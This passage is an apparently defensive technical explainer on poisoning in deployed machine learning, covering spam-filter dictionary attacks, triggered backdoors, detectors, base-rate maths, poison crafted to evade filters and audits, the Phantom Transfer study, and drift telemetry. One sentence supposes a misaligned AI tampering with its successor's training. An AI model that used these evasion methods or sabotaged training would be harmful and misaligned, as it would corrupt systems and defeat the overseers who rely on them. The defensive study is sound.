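# Anomaly alerts, data telemetry and insider controls against poisoning in deployed machine learning systems

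## How poisoning reaches a system already in use

A machine learning model gets its behaviour from examples. For a junk-mail filter, a training algorithm uses messages that people have already sorted to derive a rule for separating junk from ordinary mail. Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of those examples, or of the training process itself, to change what the model does. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks and countermeasures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the first poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated detection signatures for computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware classifiers, face recognition systems and language models.

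Other attacks change a model's input but not its parameters. In evasion, for example, a spammer misspells a word so that one message gets past a trained filter. Someone who hides instructions in a web page for a chatbot to read also changes only the input. Poisoning happens during training, and the altered behaviour stays in the model until someone retrains it on clean data or replaces it.

### A filter that learns every night

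A hypothetical mail provider runs a spam filter built from ordinary parts. Customers press one button to report a message as spam and another to rescue a message from the spam folder. Because spam changes constantly, the provider retrains the filter each night on the day's one million reported messages and replaces the old model by morning. Anyone who can get a message into that million can slightly influence how the filter behaves the next day.

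How small a say is enough? In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, tested this on SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives every word *w* a spam score:

score(*w*) = *H* · *s* / (*H* · *s* + *S* · *h*)

Here *S* and *H* are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and *s* and *h* are the numbers of each that contain the word. Suppose the set holds 5,000 messages of each kind, and the word "escrow" occurs in one spam message and nine legitimate ones. Its score is then 0.1. An attacker sends 101 messages that each contain an entire English dictionary, and the recipients correctly report them as spam. "Escrow" now occurs in 102 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.92. The same happens to thousands of other uncommon words, and legitimate mail that uses them starts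 to look like spam.

In the experiment, 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000 made the filter misjudge so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it. For the provider above, the same 1% comes to 10,000 messages a day, a small volume for bulk mail. SpamBayes was a simple learner, and a current filter would not fail at exactly the same percentage. But the same mechanism applies to current filters, and it works even when every message is labeled correctly, as in the experiment.

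### Three forms of poisoning

The dictionary attack is a form of indiscriminate poisoning, which lowers a model's overall quality. Vassilev and colleagues call this type availability poisoning because it usually makes the system unusable.

Targeted poisoning changes the output on chosen inputs only. Nelson and colleagues imagined a contractor who wants to keep a customer from seeing a rival's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam full of the rival's name, products and staff, the filter learns to associate those words with spam, and the bid goes to the spam folder. With 300 attack messages aimed at an inbox of 5,000 messages, an attacker who guessed only 30% of the words in the target message changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets, though the sample was small, at 20 target messages.

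A backdoor is behaviour, planted by poisoning, that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, the trigger. An attacker with many accounts at the mail provider could send himself harmless messages with an unusual footer and move each one out of the spam folder. The filter learns to treat the footer as a sign of good mail. Weeks later the attacker puts the same footer on real spam, and it gets through. A backdoor requires more control than the other two forms of poisoning, because the attacker must control some of the training data and, later, the input that carries the trigger. He does not always need to control the labels. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) examines "clean-label" attacks on malware detectors, in which the attacker submits harmless files that contain the trigger, other people correctly label them harmless, and the detector learns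 to treat the trigger as a sign of safety.

Some forms of poisoning are much easier to detect than others. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers overall accuracy, so a team that measures accuracy will usually notice it. But a mail filter poisoned to block one company's bids, or to pass any message with a particular footer, can be as accurate as before on ordinary mail.

### Who can write to the training pipeline

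The training pipeline consists of the systems that collect, label, store and filter data, train the model on it and release the model. A different set of people and accounts can access each stage.

| Stage | What happens in the mail filter | Who can write there |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Reported messages arrive from customers; lists of known spam arrive from other companies | Anyone who can send mail or open an account; outside data suppliers |
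| Labelling | Customers' reports become labels; reviewers settle disputed cases | Customers; staff and contractors who review |
| Storage | The day's million records wait in a database | Staff with database rights; automated accounts; anyone who has stolen either one's credentials |
| Filtering | Rules drop duplicates and malformed records | Staff who edit the rules; the same compromised accounts |
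| Training | Code reads the records and produces a new model | Engineers who change the code or its settings; authors of outside software libraries |
| Release | The new model replaces yesterday's | Staff and automated accounts that can put a model file into service |

Users can poison a system that learns from live traffic without breaking into it. *WAPP* (2026), a study of self-learning web firewalls, describes the training population of such a system as part of the attack surface. Spammers have used this method against Gmail's filter, and in 2016 Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, in less than a day. Vassilev and colleagues observe that the attackers in such cases relied on continuous updating, preparing their material after the first release and waiting for the system to take it in. If a developer trains on user ratings, someone who coaxes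 bad answers out of a chatbot and then gives them a thumbs-up may also shift the next version. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), issued with partner agencies from four countries, therefore recommends that operators handle user feedback under the same security standards as training data.

Outside suppliers can pass on poisoned data without knowing it. Many large image collections are lists of web addresses for pictures stored on other people's servers. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) showed that an attacker can buy expired domains on such a list and serve new content from them, so people who download the collection get content its curator never saw. According to the NSA guidance, controlling enough of a collection to poison it effectively would cost roughly $1,000 for many collections and as little as $60 for one of them. The 2023 study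 also described malicious edits to Wikipedia, timed just before its scheduled snapshots, that could affect up to 6.5% of the encyclopedia. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, described attacks on web-scale data as increasingly practical.

An outside attacker cannot tell whether poisoned material will survive filtering or have the intended effect. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) call this approach "spray and pray" in *AI Integrity*, a report on the most advanced AI models. But a small amount of material can be enough. They cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents planted a backdoor in language models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

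An insider, meaning a person or account with legitimate access to the pipeline, has to guess much less than an outside attacker. Insiders can read the filtering rules and write records that pass them, or leave the data alone and alter the training code. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern in 2024 for interfering with model training. Someone who steals an engineer's password gains the same access as the engineer. Banerjee and Aarne also consider AI agents possible culprits, because AI companies already use models to help write their code, and a misaligned model could tamper with its successor's training.

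Attackers can also combine these routes. In a hypothetical scenario from Banerjee and Aarne, intruders steal credentials at an AI company and use them only to study its data filters. They then plant text that will pass those filters in public code repositories, and the company collects it as part of its normal data gathering. A control that checks only for unauthorised changes inside the company would detect nothing unusual.

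### Why the defences are ad hoc

Teams choose their defences from existing engineering practice: statistics on incoming data, test sets, access rights and logs. The defences are ad hoc in the sense that nobody derives the selection from a proof that it covers every route in the table. Vassilev and colleagues describe the design of countermeasures as "an inherently ad hoc and fallible process". The learning algorithms in wide use have no equivalent of the proofs by which cryptographers can show that some of their methods are secure under stated conditions.

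Narrower guarantees exist. One method splits the training data into separate parts, trains a small model on each part and takes a vote among the models. Each inserted record goes into only one part, so it can corrupt at most one vote. Suppose the mail provider trains 1,000 such models, and 700 of them pass a message while 300 block it. An attacker must change 200 votes to force a tie, so 199 inserted records cannot change the verdict. This guarantee does not cover a dictionary attack that inserts 10,000 messages. Another drawback is that each small model would be trained on only a thousand messages. Applying such methods to very large models is still an open problem.

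In November 2019, Microsoft issued *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, guidance for security reviews of its machine learning products. In it, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) called data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, because the field had no standard ways to detect or counter it. Against targeted poisoning, they recommended sensors that examine the distribution of the data every day and raise an alert when it varies. They also recommended telemetry on skew and drift, where drift is change over time in the data a system receives, whether innocent or malicious. Their other recommendations were to validate inputs, remove harmful samples before training, and use learning algorithms that tolerate some bad data. They recommended the same measures against indiscriminate poisoning.

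The guidance's introduction describes the mitigations as "in use today to protect Microsoft products and services". That phrase covers eleven numbered threats, but for one of them the guidance recommends a technique in which, by its own account, Microsoft had invested little. The guidance is decent evidence that Microsoft had adopted measures of this general kind, but poor evidence of which product ran which check. It gives no figures on what the checks caught.

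The list also depends on the assumption that poisoning "injects outlying training samples". That description fits dictionary messages very well but fits harmless messages with an odd footer badly. When dictionary messages made up 2% of the messages in the SpamBayes experiment, they contained more than six times as many words as the whole clean training set.

Neither of the two poisoning entries lists a control on insiders, though Marshall and colleagues tell reviewers to ask who can contribute to a dataset and whether the team controls additions, updates and deletions. Their supply chain entry calls for strong authentication and access control between systems. Restrictions on what employees can change, second approvals and logs of staff activity come from general security practice, which Marshall and colleagues treat as the foundation for everything else. Later lists go a little further.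 *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats*, current customer guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends recording who changed which data and when, comparing each new model with earlier versions on the same test data, and planning how to return to an earlier version.

The NIST taxonomy of March 2025 also describes the limits of each measure. Ordinary performance figures usually expose indiscriminate poisoning, but a team that waits for them may find the damage only after the model is in service. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against", and they cite a proof that no defence can succeed in general against attacks on a whole subgroup of inputs. To reduce the risk, they suggest access controls, checks on data and records of its origin. Training methods that limit the influence of any single record can also help, though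 they reduce accuracy somewhat.

There is far more research on backdoors, but most of it concerns image classifiers and fixed-pattern triggers. Two well-known techniques for cleaning training data failed when other researchers tried them on clean-label backdoors in malware classifiers. Defences are also hard to compare because the field lacks reliable benchmarks and papers test under different assumptions. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that operators need to combine countermeasures specific to machine learning with ordinary software security. They also argue that keeping malicious insiders out of the supply chain will matter more if undetectable backdoors prove practical.

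Frequent retraining also makes poisoning harder to defend against. Most standard defences assume that only a small fraction of the training data is bad, and *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) argues that this makes them a poor fit for models that learn from a succession of new datasets. In the mail filter's case, ten thousand poisoned messages are 1% of one day's reports, but they could be nearly all of that day's reports in a less common language.

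Daily defense relies mostly on three of these measures, called layers because an attack must get past several of them. Anomaly alerts warn the team when a record, batch or action differs from the expected pattern by more than a set threshold, such as when thousands of spam reports arrive within an hour from accounts opened that morning. Telemetry continuously measures the data, the pipeline and the running model, from the daily share of messages that customers rescue to the error rate of each night's new filter. Insider controls limit what any person or account with legitimate access can change and record the changes made, so that one engineer, or someone with one stolen password, cannot alone rewrite the stored labels and release the resulting model.

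## Flagging suspicious training records

The earliest point at which a team can stop poison is before training, by examining records one at a time. A program gives each record a number, its anomaly score, and raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold. Most detectors of this kind follow a procedure that Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, set out in general form:

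1. Compute summary figures from the training data, such as the average record in each class. (A class is all the records with one label. The mail filter has two, spam and legitimate mail.)
2. Use those figures to compute a score *s*(*x*, *y*) for every record, where *x* is the record's content written as a list of numbers and *y* is its label.
3. Choose a threshold for each class, for example so that 5% of its records score above it.
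4. Remove the records above the threshold and train on the rest.

A team can drop a flagged record, quarantine it or send it to a human reviewer. Dropping it requires no labour, and a provider with a million new messages every night can easily spare the data. But the program also drops legitimate but unusual records, such as mail in a less common language, and nobody finds out whether an attack took place. Quarantine keeps the record out of that night's training and stores it with its score and sender, so that staff can restore it later or compare it with the next week's alerts. Human review gives the most information and costs the most. A team can also set two thresholds, so that the program drops the most extreme records and sends those between the thresholds to a reviewer.

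### Distance from a class centre

A simple score is the distance between a record and the average of its class:

*s*(*x*, *y*) = ‖*x* − μ(*y*)‖

Here μ(*y*) is the average of all records with label *y*, and the bars stand for straight-line distance. Suppose the mail provider describes each message by two numbers, the count of different words in hundreds and the count of links, and the average spam message is (0.8, 4). A spam message with 120 different words and six links is (1.2, 6), and its score is √(0.4² + 2²), or about 2. The dictionary in the experiment by Nelson and colleagues held 98,568 words, so a message containing all of them scores about 985, far above any sensible threshold. A harmless message with an odd footer has an ordinary number of words and links, so it scores about as low as similar messages and passes.

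A variant called the slab score counts only differences that matter for telling the classes apart:

*s*(*x*, *y*) = |(μ(spam) − μ(legitimate)) · (*x* − μ(*y*))|

The dot product multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the results. A message scores high if it lies far out along the line between the two averages, and low if it is strange only in ways unrelated to that line.

Both scores depend on which data the averages are computed from. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) points out that if a team uses the same data it wants to clean, an attacker can choose poison that shifts the boundary between accepted and rejected records. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) assumes a clean starting set that the attacker cannot change. For the mail provider, that might be a few thousand messages checked by staff, though spam changes so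 fast that the set would soon need replacing. Computing the averages from uncleaned data is less of a problem when poison makes up a few per cent of the data or less. Koh and colleagues note that the average then moves very little, because the filter removes any single record extreme enough to shift it far.

### Training with and without the record

Distance shows how a record looks. Reject On Negative Impact, which Nelson and colleagues introduced in their 2008 spam-filter study, measures what the record does to the model. For each candidate message *x*:

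1. Draw at random a small training set *T* of 20 messages and a validation set *V* of 50 messages from the existing mail.
2. Train a filter on *T* and count how many messages in *V* it classifies correctly.
3. Train another filter on *T* plus *x* and count again.
4. Repeat with five separate draws and average the change:

   impact(*x*) = ⅕ Σ [correct on *V* after training on *T* and *x* − correct on *V* after training on *T*]

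5. Reject *x* if the impact is below a negative threshold.

The training set is deliberately limited to 21 messages so that a single message can visibly change the filter. With a million messages, the effect of one would be too small to distinguish from noise.

Nelson and colleagues tested the method on 120 ordinary spam messages and seven variants of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. The most harmful practical version of that attack, built from words common in online newsgroups, had made the filter misjudge 36% of legitimate mail when it made up 1% of the training mail. Every attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter recognised by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. Any threshold between the two figures caught all the attack messages with no false alarms.

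The method failed against the contractor who wanted to block a rival's bid. His messages make the filter more likely to misclassify one future email, but that email is not in the validation set, so validation accuracy barely changes. The method would also miss a backdoor, because no validation message contains the trigger. It also requires a lot of computation: testing a million messages a night with five draws each means five million extra training runs. Each run is quick in SpamBayes, which trains by counting words, but this many runs would be infeasible for a large neural network.

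The same study also tested leaving the poison in and recalculating the filter's cut-off scores at each retraining. Legitimate mail no longer went to the spam folder, but with 1% poison the filter put almost all real spam in its "unsure" category.

### Reading the model's internal representations

A neural network processes an input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list at a late layer is the network's internal representation of the input. Two inputs that look alike to a person can have very different representations, which makes representations useful for finding backdoors. The team trains a network on the suspect data, poison included, and then examines how the network represents each training record.

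*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) explains why this can work. A poisoned network labels both a genuine picture of a bird and a picture of a plane with a trigger as "bird", but it uses the bird's features in the first case and the plane's features plus the trigger in the second. The method takes the last hidden layer's activations for every record in a class, compresses them to a few dimensions, and splits them into two groups with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centres and moves the centres until the groups stop changing. If the class contains poison, one group should hold most of it. But as *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes, k-means produces two groups whether or not there is any poison, so the team needs another test, such as whether one group is suspiciously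 small, before it removes anything.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, replaced the grouping with a score. For each class, their algorithm does the following:

1. Compute the representation *R*(*xᵢ*) of every record in the class, and their average *R̄*.
2. Find the direction *v* along which the representations vary most. (In the language of linear algebra, *v* is the top singular vector of the matrix whose rows are *R*(*xᵢ*) − *R̄*.)
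3. Score each record by how far it lies from the average in that direction: *sᵢ* = ((*R*(*xᵢ*) − *R̄*) · *v*)².
4. Remove the 1.5 × *ε* records with the highest scores, where *ε* is an upper limit on the number of poisoned records, and retrain from the beginning.

In a simplified case, 95 clean records lie at 0 along *v* and five poisoned ones lie at 10. The average is 0.5, so each clean record scores 0.25 and each poisoned one scores 90.25.

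The experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. With 250 poisoned images added to one class, the backdoor usually worked on more than 80% of test images with the trigger. After one round of removal and retraining, the backdoor's success rate was typically within about one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. In the worst case in the main results, 57 of the 250 poisoned images remained, but the success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. The same calculation did not work on raw pixels.

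To achieve these good results, the algorithm also discards many clean images. It cannot identify which class contains the poison, so with *ε* at 250 it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in all, of which at most 250 are poisoned. It also needs an estimate of *ε*, which a team under attack does not have. Rare poison is also harder to find. Tran and colleagues prove that their method separates poisoned from clean records if the squared distance between the two groups' averages is at least 6σ²/*p*, where *p* is the poisoned share and σ² limits how much each group varies in any direction. At a share of 5%, the averages must be about 11σ apart. At 100 records in a million, they must be about 245σ apart. The method may still work at smaller distances, but the proof does not guarantee it.

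Attackers can also keep the representations close together. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the spectral method on poisoned images that show no visible trigger. Of 800 images, 100 were poisoned, and the test favoured the defence by revealing which class was poisoned and letting it flag 135 images. The defence found none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes, and almost half in its best case. Researchers continue to adapt the method, for example to models that process program code. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), every attack tested on such models succeeded 100% of the time, even when only 1% of the data was poisoned.

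### Review by a language model

A language model can flag suspicious records when the data is text. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.1-mini for this. The model first reads up to 1,000 randomly chosen records and describes any suspicious themes. It then reads every record in the dataset and judges, yes or no, whether it fits that description.

On a known backdoor dataset, in which the trigger was the inserted word "BadMagick", this reviewer caught every poisoned record. It also flagged 6% of the others, partly because some of them contained harmful material without the trigger. A filter that needs much less compute caught all the poisoned records with no false alarms. It compares how often each word occurs in the suspect data and in a reference dataset, and removes records containing an unusually frequent word. But on a subtler dataset, which changes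 a model's behaviour through innocent-looking facts about Israeli dishes, the word filter caught nothing, while a language model given a description of the attack caught every poisoned record.

### What a low base rate does to the alerts

A detector with a low error rate can still produce almost nothing but false alarms, because poison is rare. Suppose that 100 of the mail provider's one million nightly records are poisoned, and that the detector catches 90% of poisoned records and has a false positive rate of 1%. It correctly flags 90 records. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 clean records, which is about 10,000. The team gets about 10,090 alerts, of which 90 are real, so the precision of alerts is 0.9%. In general:

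precision = (*d* × *P*) / (*d* × *P* + *f* × *C*)

where *P* and *C* are the numbers of poisoned and clean records, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false positive rate.

Raising the threshold reduces the number of alerts but lets more poisoned records through. The figures below illustrate the usual tradeoff and are invented, except those from the calculation above. Review time assumes one minute per alert.

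| Threshold | Poison caught | False positive rate | Alerts per night | Precision | Poison missed | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 99 of 100 | 5% | 50,094 | 0.2% | 1 | 835 hours |
| Low | 90 of 100 | 1% | 10,089 | 0.9% | 10 | 168 hours |
| High | 60 of 100 | 0.1% | 1,060 | 5.7% | 40 | 18 hours |
| Very high | 30 of 100 | 0.01% | 130 | 23% | 70 | 2 hours |

Reviewing the records flagged in the second row would take 21 people a full working day, every day, and most of them would never see a poisoned message. Dropping all 10,089 records automatically loses only 1% of the data, so for this provider dropping is more realistic at low thresholds, and review makes sense only at high ones. The best choice also depends on how many poisoned records the attack needs. If 70 surviving records are enough for a backdoor, the setting in the last row would not prevent it, though the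 provider could still detect the attempt from the 30 real alerts.

An alert is more likely to be correct in a bulk attack because a larger share of the records is poisoned. If 10,000 of the million messages are poisoned, as in the dictionary attack, the same detector with a 1% false positive rate gives 9,000 real alerts and 9,900 false ones, a precision of 48%.

At a million records a night, published error rates can imply many false alerts. Reject On Negative Impact raised no false alarms on 120 clean messages, but its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 2.5%, or 25,000 false alerts a night. The language-model reviewer flagged 7.8% of a dataset that contained no poison, which would come to 78,000 a night.

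### Poison that looks ordinary

All these calculations hold only if poisoned records tend to score higher than clean ones, and an attacker who plans for the detector can prevent that. In 2018 Koh and colleagues tested such attacks against five detectors: the two distance scores above, one based on each record's distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour, one based on how badly a trained model fits the record, and one that looks for records outside the main patterns of variation in the data. Each detector removed the 5% of records in each class that looked most anomalous. Earlier attacks, designed without regard to defences, did not get past these detectors.

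The new attacks raised the spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24% on the Enron dataset, which has 4,137 training messages, by adding poison equal to 3% of the clean data (about 124 messages). On a set of IMDB film reviews, the same share of poison raised the error rate from 12% to 29%.

The attacks combined two methods. The first was to place poisoned records close together. A record with five near-identical companions gets a low neighbour score, and a model that might have ignored one such record is more likely to fit the whole group. Concentrating the poison also does not weaken it. For common two-class linear models, Koh and colleagues proved that if any set of poisoned records inside the filter's limits can produce a given model, then copies of just two distinct records can produce it too. Grouping does not evade distance scores, so the second method was to search within the filter's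 threshold for the records that do the most damage.

The attacker in these experiments had large advantages, including copies of the clean training data and the test set, and the models were simple linear classifiers. The poisoned data also had to satisfy only statistical rules. A poisoned email was a list of word counts that might not match any grammatical sentence, so a person reading it could have noticed something wrong.

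When grouped poison evades a detector that looks for isolated records, a team can instead look for records that are too close together. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (Gulciftci and Gursoy, 2025) applies this approach to beta poisoning, which produces tight clusters. The detector flags any record whose average distance to its neighbours is below a threshold. It made no mistakes on two image datasets with the threshold between 3 and 5, but it missed poison at lower thresholds and flagged more and more clean images at higher ones.

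That result came from a detector whose designers knew the attack and could choose the threshold after seeing which records were poisoned. One fifth of the data was poisoned, so precision was far higher than it would be in deployment. Another of Gulciftci and Gursoy's detectors compares the most common label among a record's nearest neighbours with the most common label in a wider circle. It reached a precision of 54.5% on handwritten digits. Its published scores imply that it flagged about 21% of the clean images. If only 100 records in a million were poisoned, the same error rate would give a precision of about 0.05%. Gulciftci and Gursoy left attacks designed to evade their detectors to future work.

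The problem also affects regression models, which predict a number, such as the interest rate on a loan, rather than a class. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) designed an attack with an adjustable balance between damage and the risk of detection, and tested it on four datasets covering loans, heart disease, house prices and household energy use. The attacker did not know which defence was in place. When the attack gave most weight to stealth, most of the defences left the model with a larger error than no defence would have.

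TRIM, one of the defences, repeatedly fits a model, keeps the records that the model predicts best, and fits again. This works while the clean records dominate. Once there is enough poison, the model shifts towards it, the clean records have the larger errors, and TRIM throws them away. In a synthetic example, this began when about 24% of the records were poisoned, even though TRIM was given the exact number of poisoned records. A share that high is unlikely for the mail provider as a whole, but if a factory collects data from hundreds of identical sensors, an attacker could reach it through a single security flaw.

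Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also offer a replacement, BayesClean. It fits a model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty estimate for every record. It accepts records near the prediction, flags those further away for inspection, and rejects the furthest. It doesn't need an estimate of the share of records that are poisoned. It beat most of the other defences when that share exceeded 20% to 30%, but was only about as good as they were at low shares. On neural networks, in some settings the model still did worse with BayesClean than with no defence.

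### Phantom Transfer

A careful reader might have spotted Koh and colleagues' poison. *Phantom Transfer* tested poison that reads like ordinary text against filters that were in some cases given a full description of the attack.

Draganov and colleagues considered a company that fine-tunes a language model (trains an existing model further) on example questions and answers. The questions came from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 everyday instructions. A "teacher" model, either Google's Gemma-3-12B or OpenAI's GPT-4.1, answered them briefly while following a hidden instruction to admire a target: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom. Filters then deleted every answer with a detectable reference to the target. The remaining answers were ones like "59°", given when converting 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit.

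The researchers trained four "student" models on these answers: OLMo-2-13B, Gemma-3-12B, GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini. They then asked each student 50 questions like "name your favourite country". Over 32 training runs, the students named the target 51% of the time on average, compared with 0.25% after training on answers from a teacher without the hidden instruction. The effect also appeared in three further students from other model families, with rates from 6% to 96%. But GPT-4.1 failed as a teacher to pass on admiration for Stalin, and in a wider test with 30 public figures, the preference for some of them did not change.

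The basic form of the defences looks for poisoning in general. The fully informed form, which the paper calls an "oracle", has details that no real defender would have, such as the attack's target and method, or a clean copy of the same dataset. The table gives the share of GPT-4.1 Mini's answers that named the target after it trained on data from the Gemma-3 teacher.

| Defence applied to the data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
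|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 76% | 65% | 46% |
| Remove 10% of examples at random | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency, basic | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency, fully informed | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Language-model review, basic | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Language-model review, fully informed | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Another model rewrites every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
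| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| SPECTRE (a refined spectral method) | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| Isolation forest (a general outlier detector) | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on the actual poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

The attack survived ten data-level defences, as well as random removal, which was included only for comparison. The classifier, trained on labelled examples of all four attacks, stopped one of them completely. Rewriting every answer helped most overall, reducing the average across all four students to 36%, compared with 56% after random removal.

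The after-training figures are a harsh test of any filter that removes records. Every example in the dataset was poisoned by default, so the remainder was still 100% poison whatever a filter deleted. The detection rates are better evidence. The word-frequency and language-model filters flagged between 0.1% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as in clean data, so they could not tell the two apart. These filters were not badly built. Besides the "BadMagick" dataset, Draganov and colleagues tested an informed reviewer, this time using the larger GPT-5, on two known attacks that hide quiz answers in innocent wording. For each attack, it removed all 1,035 poisoned examples and kept all 1,035 clean ones.

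Another experiment planted a backdoor using a dataset of 50,000 examples, half of them clean. The trained model showed a preference for Catholicism mainly when the question mentioned Reagan. The backdoor survived both the fully informed reviewer and the rewriting.

The researchers then audited the models trained in the attacks that promoted Reagan. One audit used Petri, a tool in which one language model questions another and a third judges the conversation. With Petri's standard instructions, the poisoned models scored between 6.2 and 7.8 out of 10 for "needs attention", and an unpoisoned Gemma-3 scored 6.4. Simple questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" worked better. A judge model flagged a problem in every evaluation of the poisoned models and in 30% of evaluations of the clean one. It was much worse at identifying the problem, and for two of the four student models it never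 mentioned Reagan. A third method, which starts a sentence such as "My loyalty is to" and lets the model finish it, raised suspicion in 60% and 100% of evaluations for the two models that allowed it, compared with 40% for the clean model.

The audits were weaker against the backdoor, because an auditor who does not know the trigger mostly sees a normal model. Direct questions raised suspicion in 20%, 10%, 80% and 0% of evaluations for the four students, compared with 10% for the clean model. The judge never identified a backdoor from the answers.

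The threat to a live system depends on what share of the training data an attacker controls. The attack's success rose with the poisoned share, not the number of poisoned examples, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. This contrasts with the experiment in which 250 documents were enough at every model size. Someone who can add 1% to the mail provider's nightly data would probably achieve little with this method, but a supplier who delivers a complete fine-tuning dataset has the control that the experiments assume. The study covered only short answers and tested the defences against only one kind of goal, a preference for a person, country or religion. The attack also worked for another kind of goal, making a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, claim to be conscious in 56% of its answers to questions on the subject, against 16% after clean training. The examples looked harmless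 to the researchers, but they did not test whether human reviewers would notice a pattern that the filters missed.

Draganov and colleagues conclude that teams cannot rely on data filters against sophisticated poisoning and should add lineage (the record of where each piece of data came from), checks on the dataset as a whole, and audits of the trained model, preferably ones that examine its internal workings. Given their own audit results, the case for lineage is stronger than the case for audits. An accurate record of origin would show that an unapproved model had written the answers, even if each answer looked innocent. Mixing in clean examples also weakened the attack, but a team can do that only if it already has enough data whose origin it trusts.

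## Tracking changes in the data from day to day

Filters that score one record at a time miss poisoned records that look ordinary, but a batch of them can still change the totals. If the mail provider's customers usually move 20,000 messages a night out of the spam folder and one night move 60,000, the staff have a reason to investigate even if every message looks harmless. Teams therefore collect telemetry on the data as a whole and compare each day's figures with a baseline of values expected from past data.

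### Measures, baselines and alerts

The mail provider could track five kinds of figures.

| Measure | Example in the mail filter | Poisoning that could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of a feature | Number of different words per message | Dictionary messages |
| Distribution of labels | Share of the day's reports that say "spam" | A campaign that reports spam as legitimate |
| Volume per source | Reports per account, network or outside supplier | A few accounts that supply much of the data |
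| Missing values | Messages without a date or sender address | A script that fills in only the fields it needs |
| Rate of user corrections | Share of filtered messages that customers rescue | Mass rescues of messages with an odd footer |

The rate of corrections can also rise after the fact, when a poisoned filter goes into service and customers start to undo its mistakes.

A baseline can come from a fixed period that staff have checked or from a rolling window, such as the previous 60 days. For each measure, a program computes the mean and standard deviation over the baseline and raises an alert when today's value is more than three standard deviations from the mean. Sunday's mail differs from Monday's, so comparing each day with earlier days of the same weekday gives fewer false alarms. Some will remain, because a measure that follows a bell curve crosses the threshold by chance on 0.27%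 of days. A team with 200 such measures can expect a false alert about every second day.

An average can stay the same while the distribution behind it changes, for example if very short and very long messages both become more common. The population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring, compares whole distributions. The team sorts the records into bins and computes

PSI = Σ (*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*) · ln(*aᵢ* / *bᵢ*)

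where *bᵢ* is the share of records in bin *i* in the baseline and *aᵢ* is the share today. The index is zero if the two distributions match, and every difference adds to it. Suppose that long messages become more common one day:

| Words in the message | Baseline | Today | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| 101 to 300 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| More than 300 | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |
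| Total | | | 0.063 |

A common rule of thumb treats values below 0.1 as stable and values above 0.25 as a major change. This rule is far too lenient for detecting poisoning. If dictionary messages make up 1% of the day's mail, the three shares become 49.5%, 29.7% and 20.8%, and the PSI is only 0.0004. Chance alone would produce a PSI of about 0.000004 between two days of a million messages each, so the change is real, but it is far below the 0.1 threshold. The team could add a bin for messages of more than 10,000 words, which might normally hold ten messages a day. The attack would raise that count to about 10,000, but the PSI would rise only to 0.07. A team would do better to base the threshold on the index's past values and set separate alerts on the counts in rare bins.

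### How much poison an average can hide

A short calculation gives the limit of such measures. Suppose that a share *e* of the records is poisoned, and that the poisoned records differ from the clean ones by *D* on average in some feature. The mean of the whole dataset then moves by *eD*. The mean of *n* records also varies by chance, with a standard error of *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of individual records. The shift exceeds *z* standard errors if

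*eD* > *z* · *s* / √*n*, that is, if *n* > (*z* · *s* / *eD*)²

If the poison is quite unusual, with *D* = 3*s*, and the alert threshold is *z* = 3, the formula reduces to *n* > 1/*e*².

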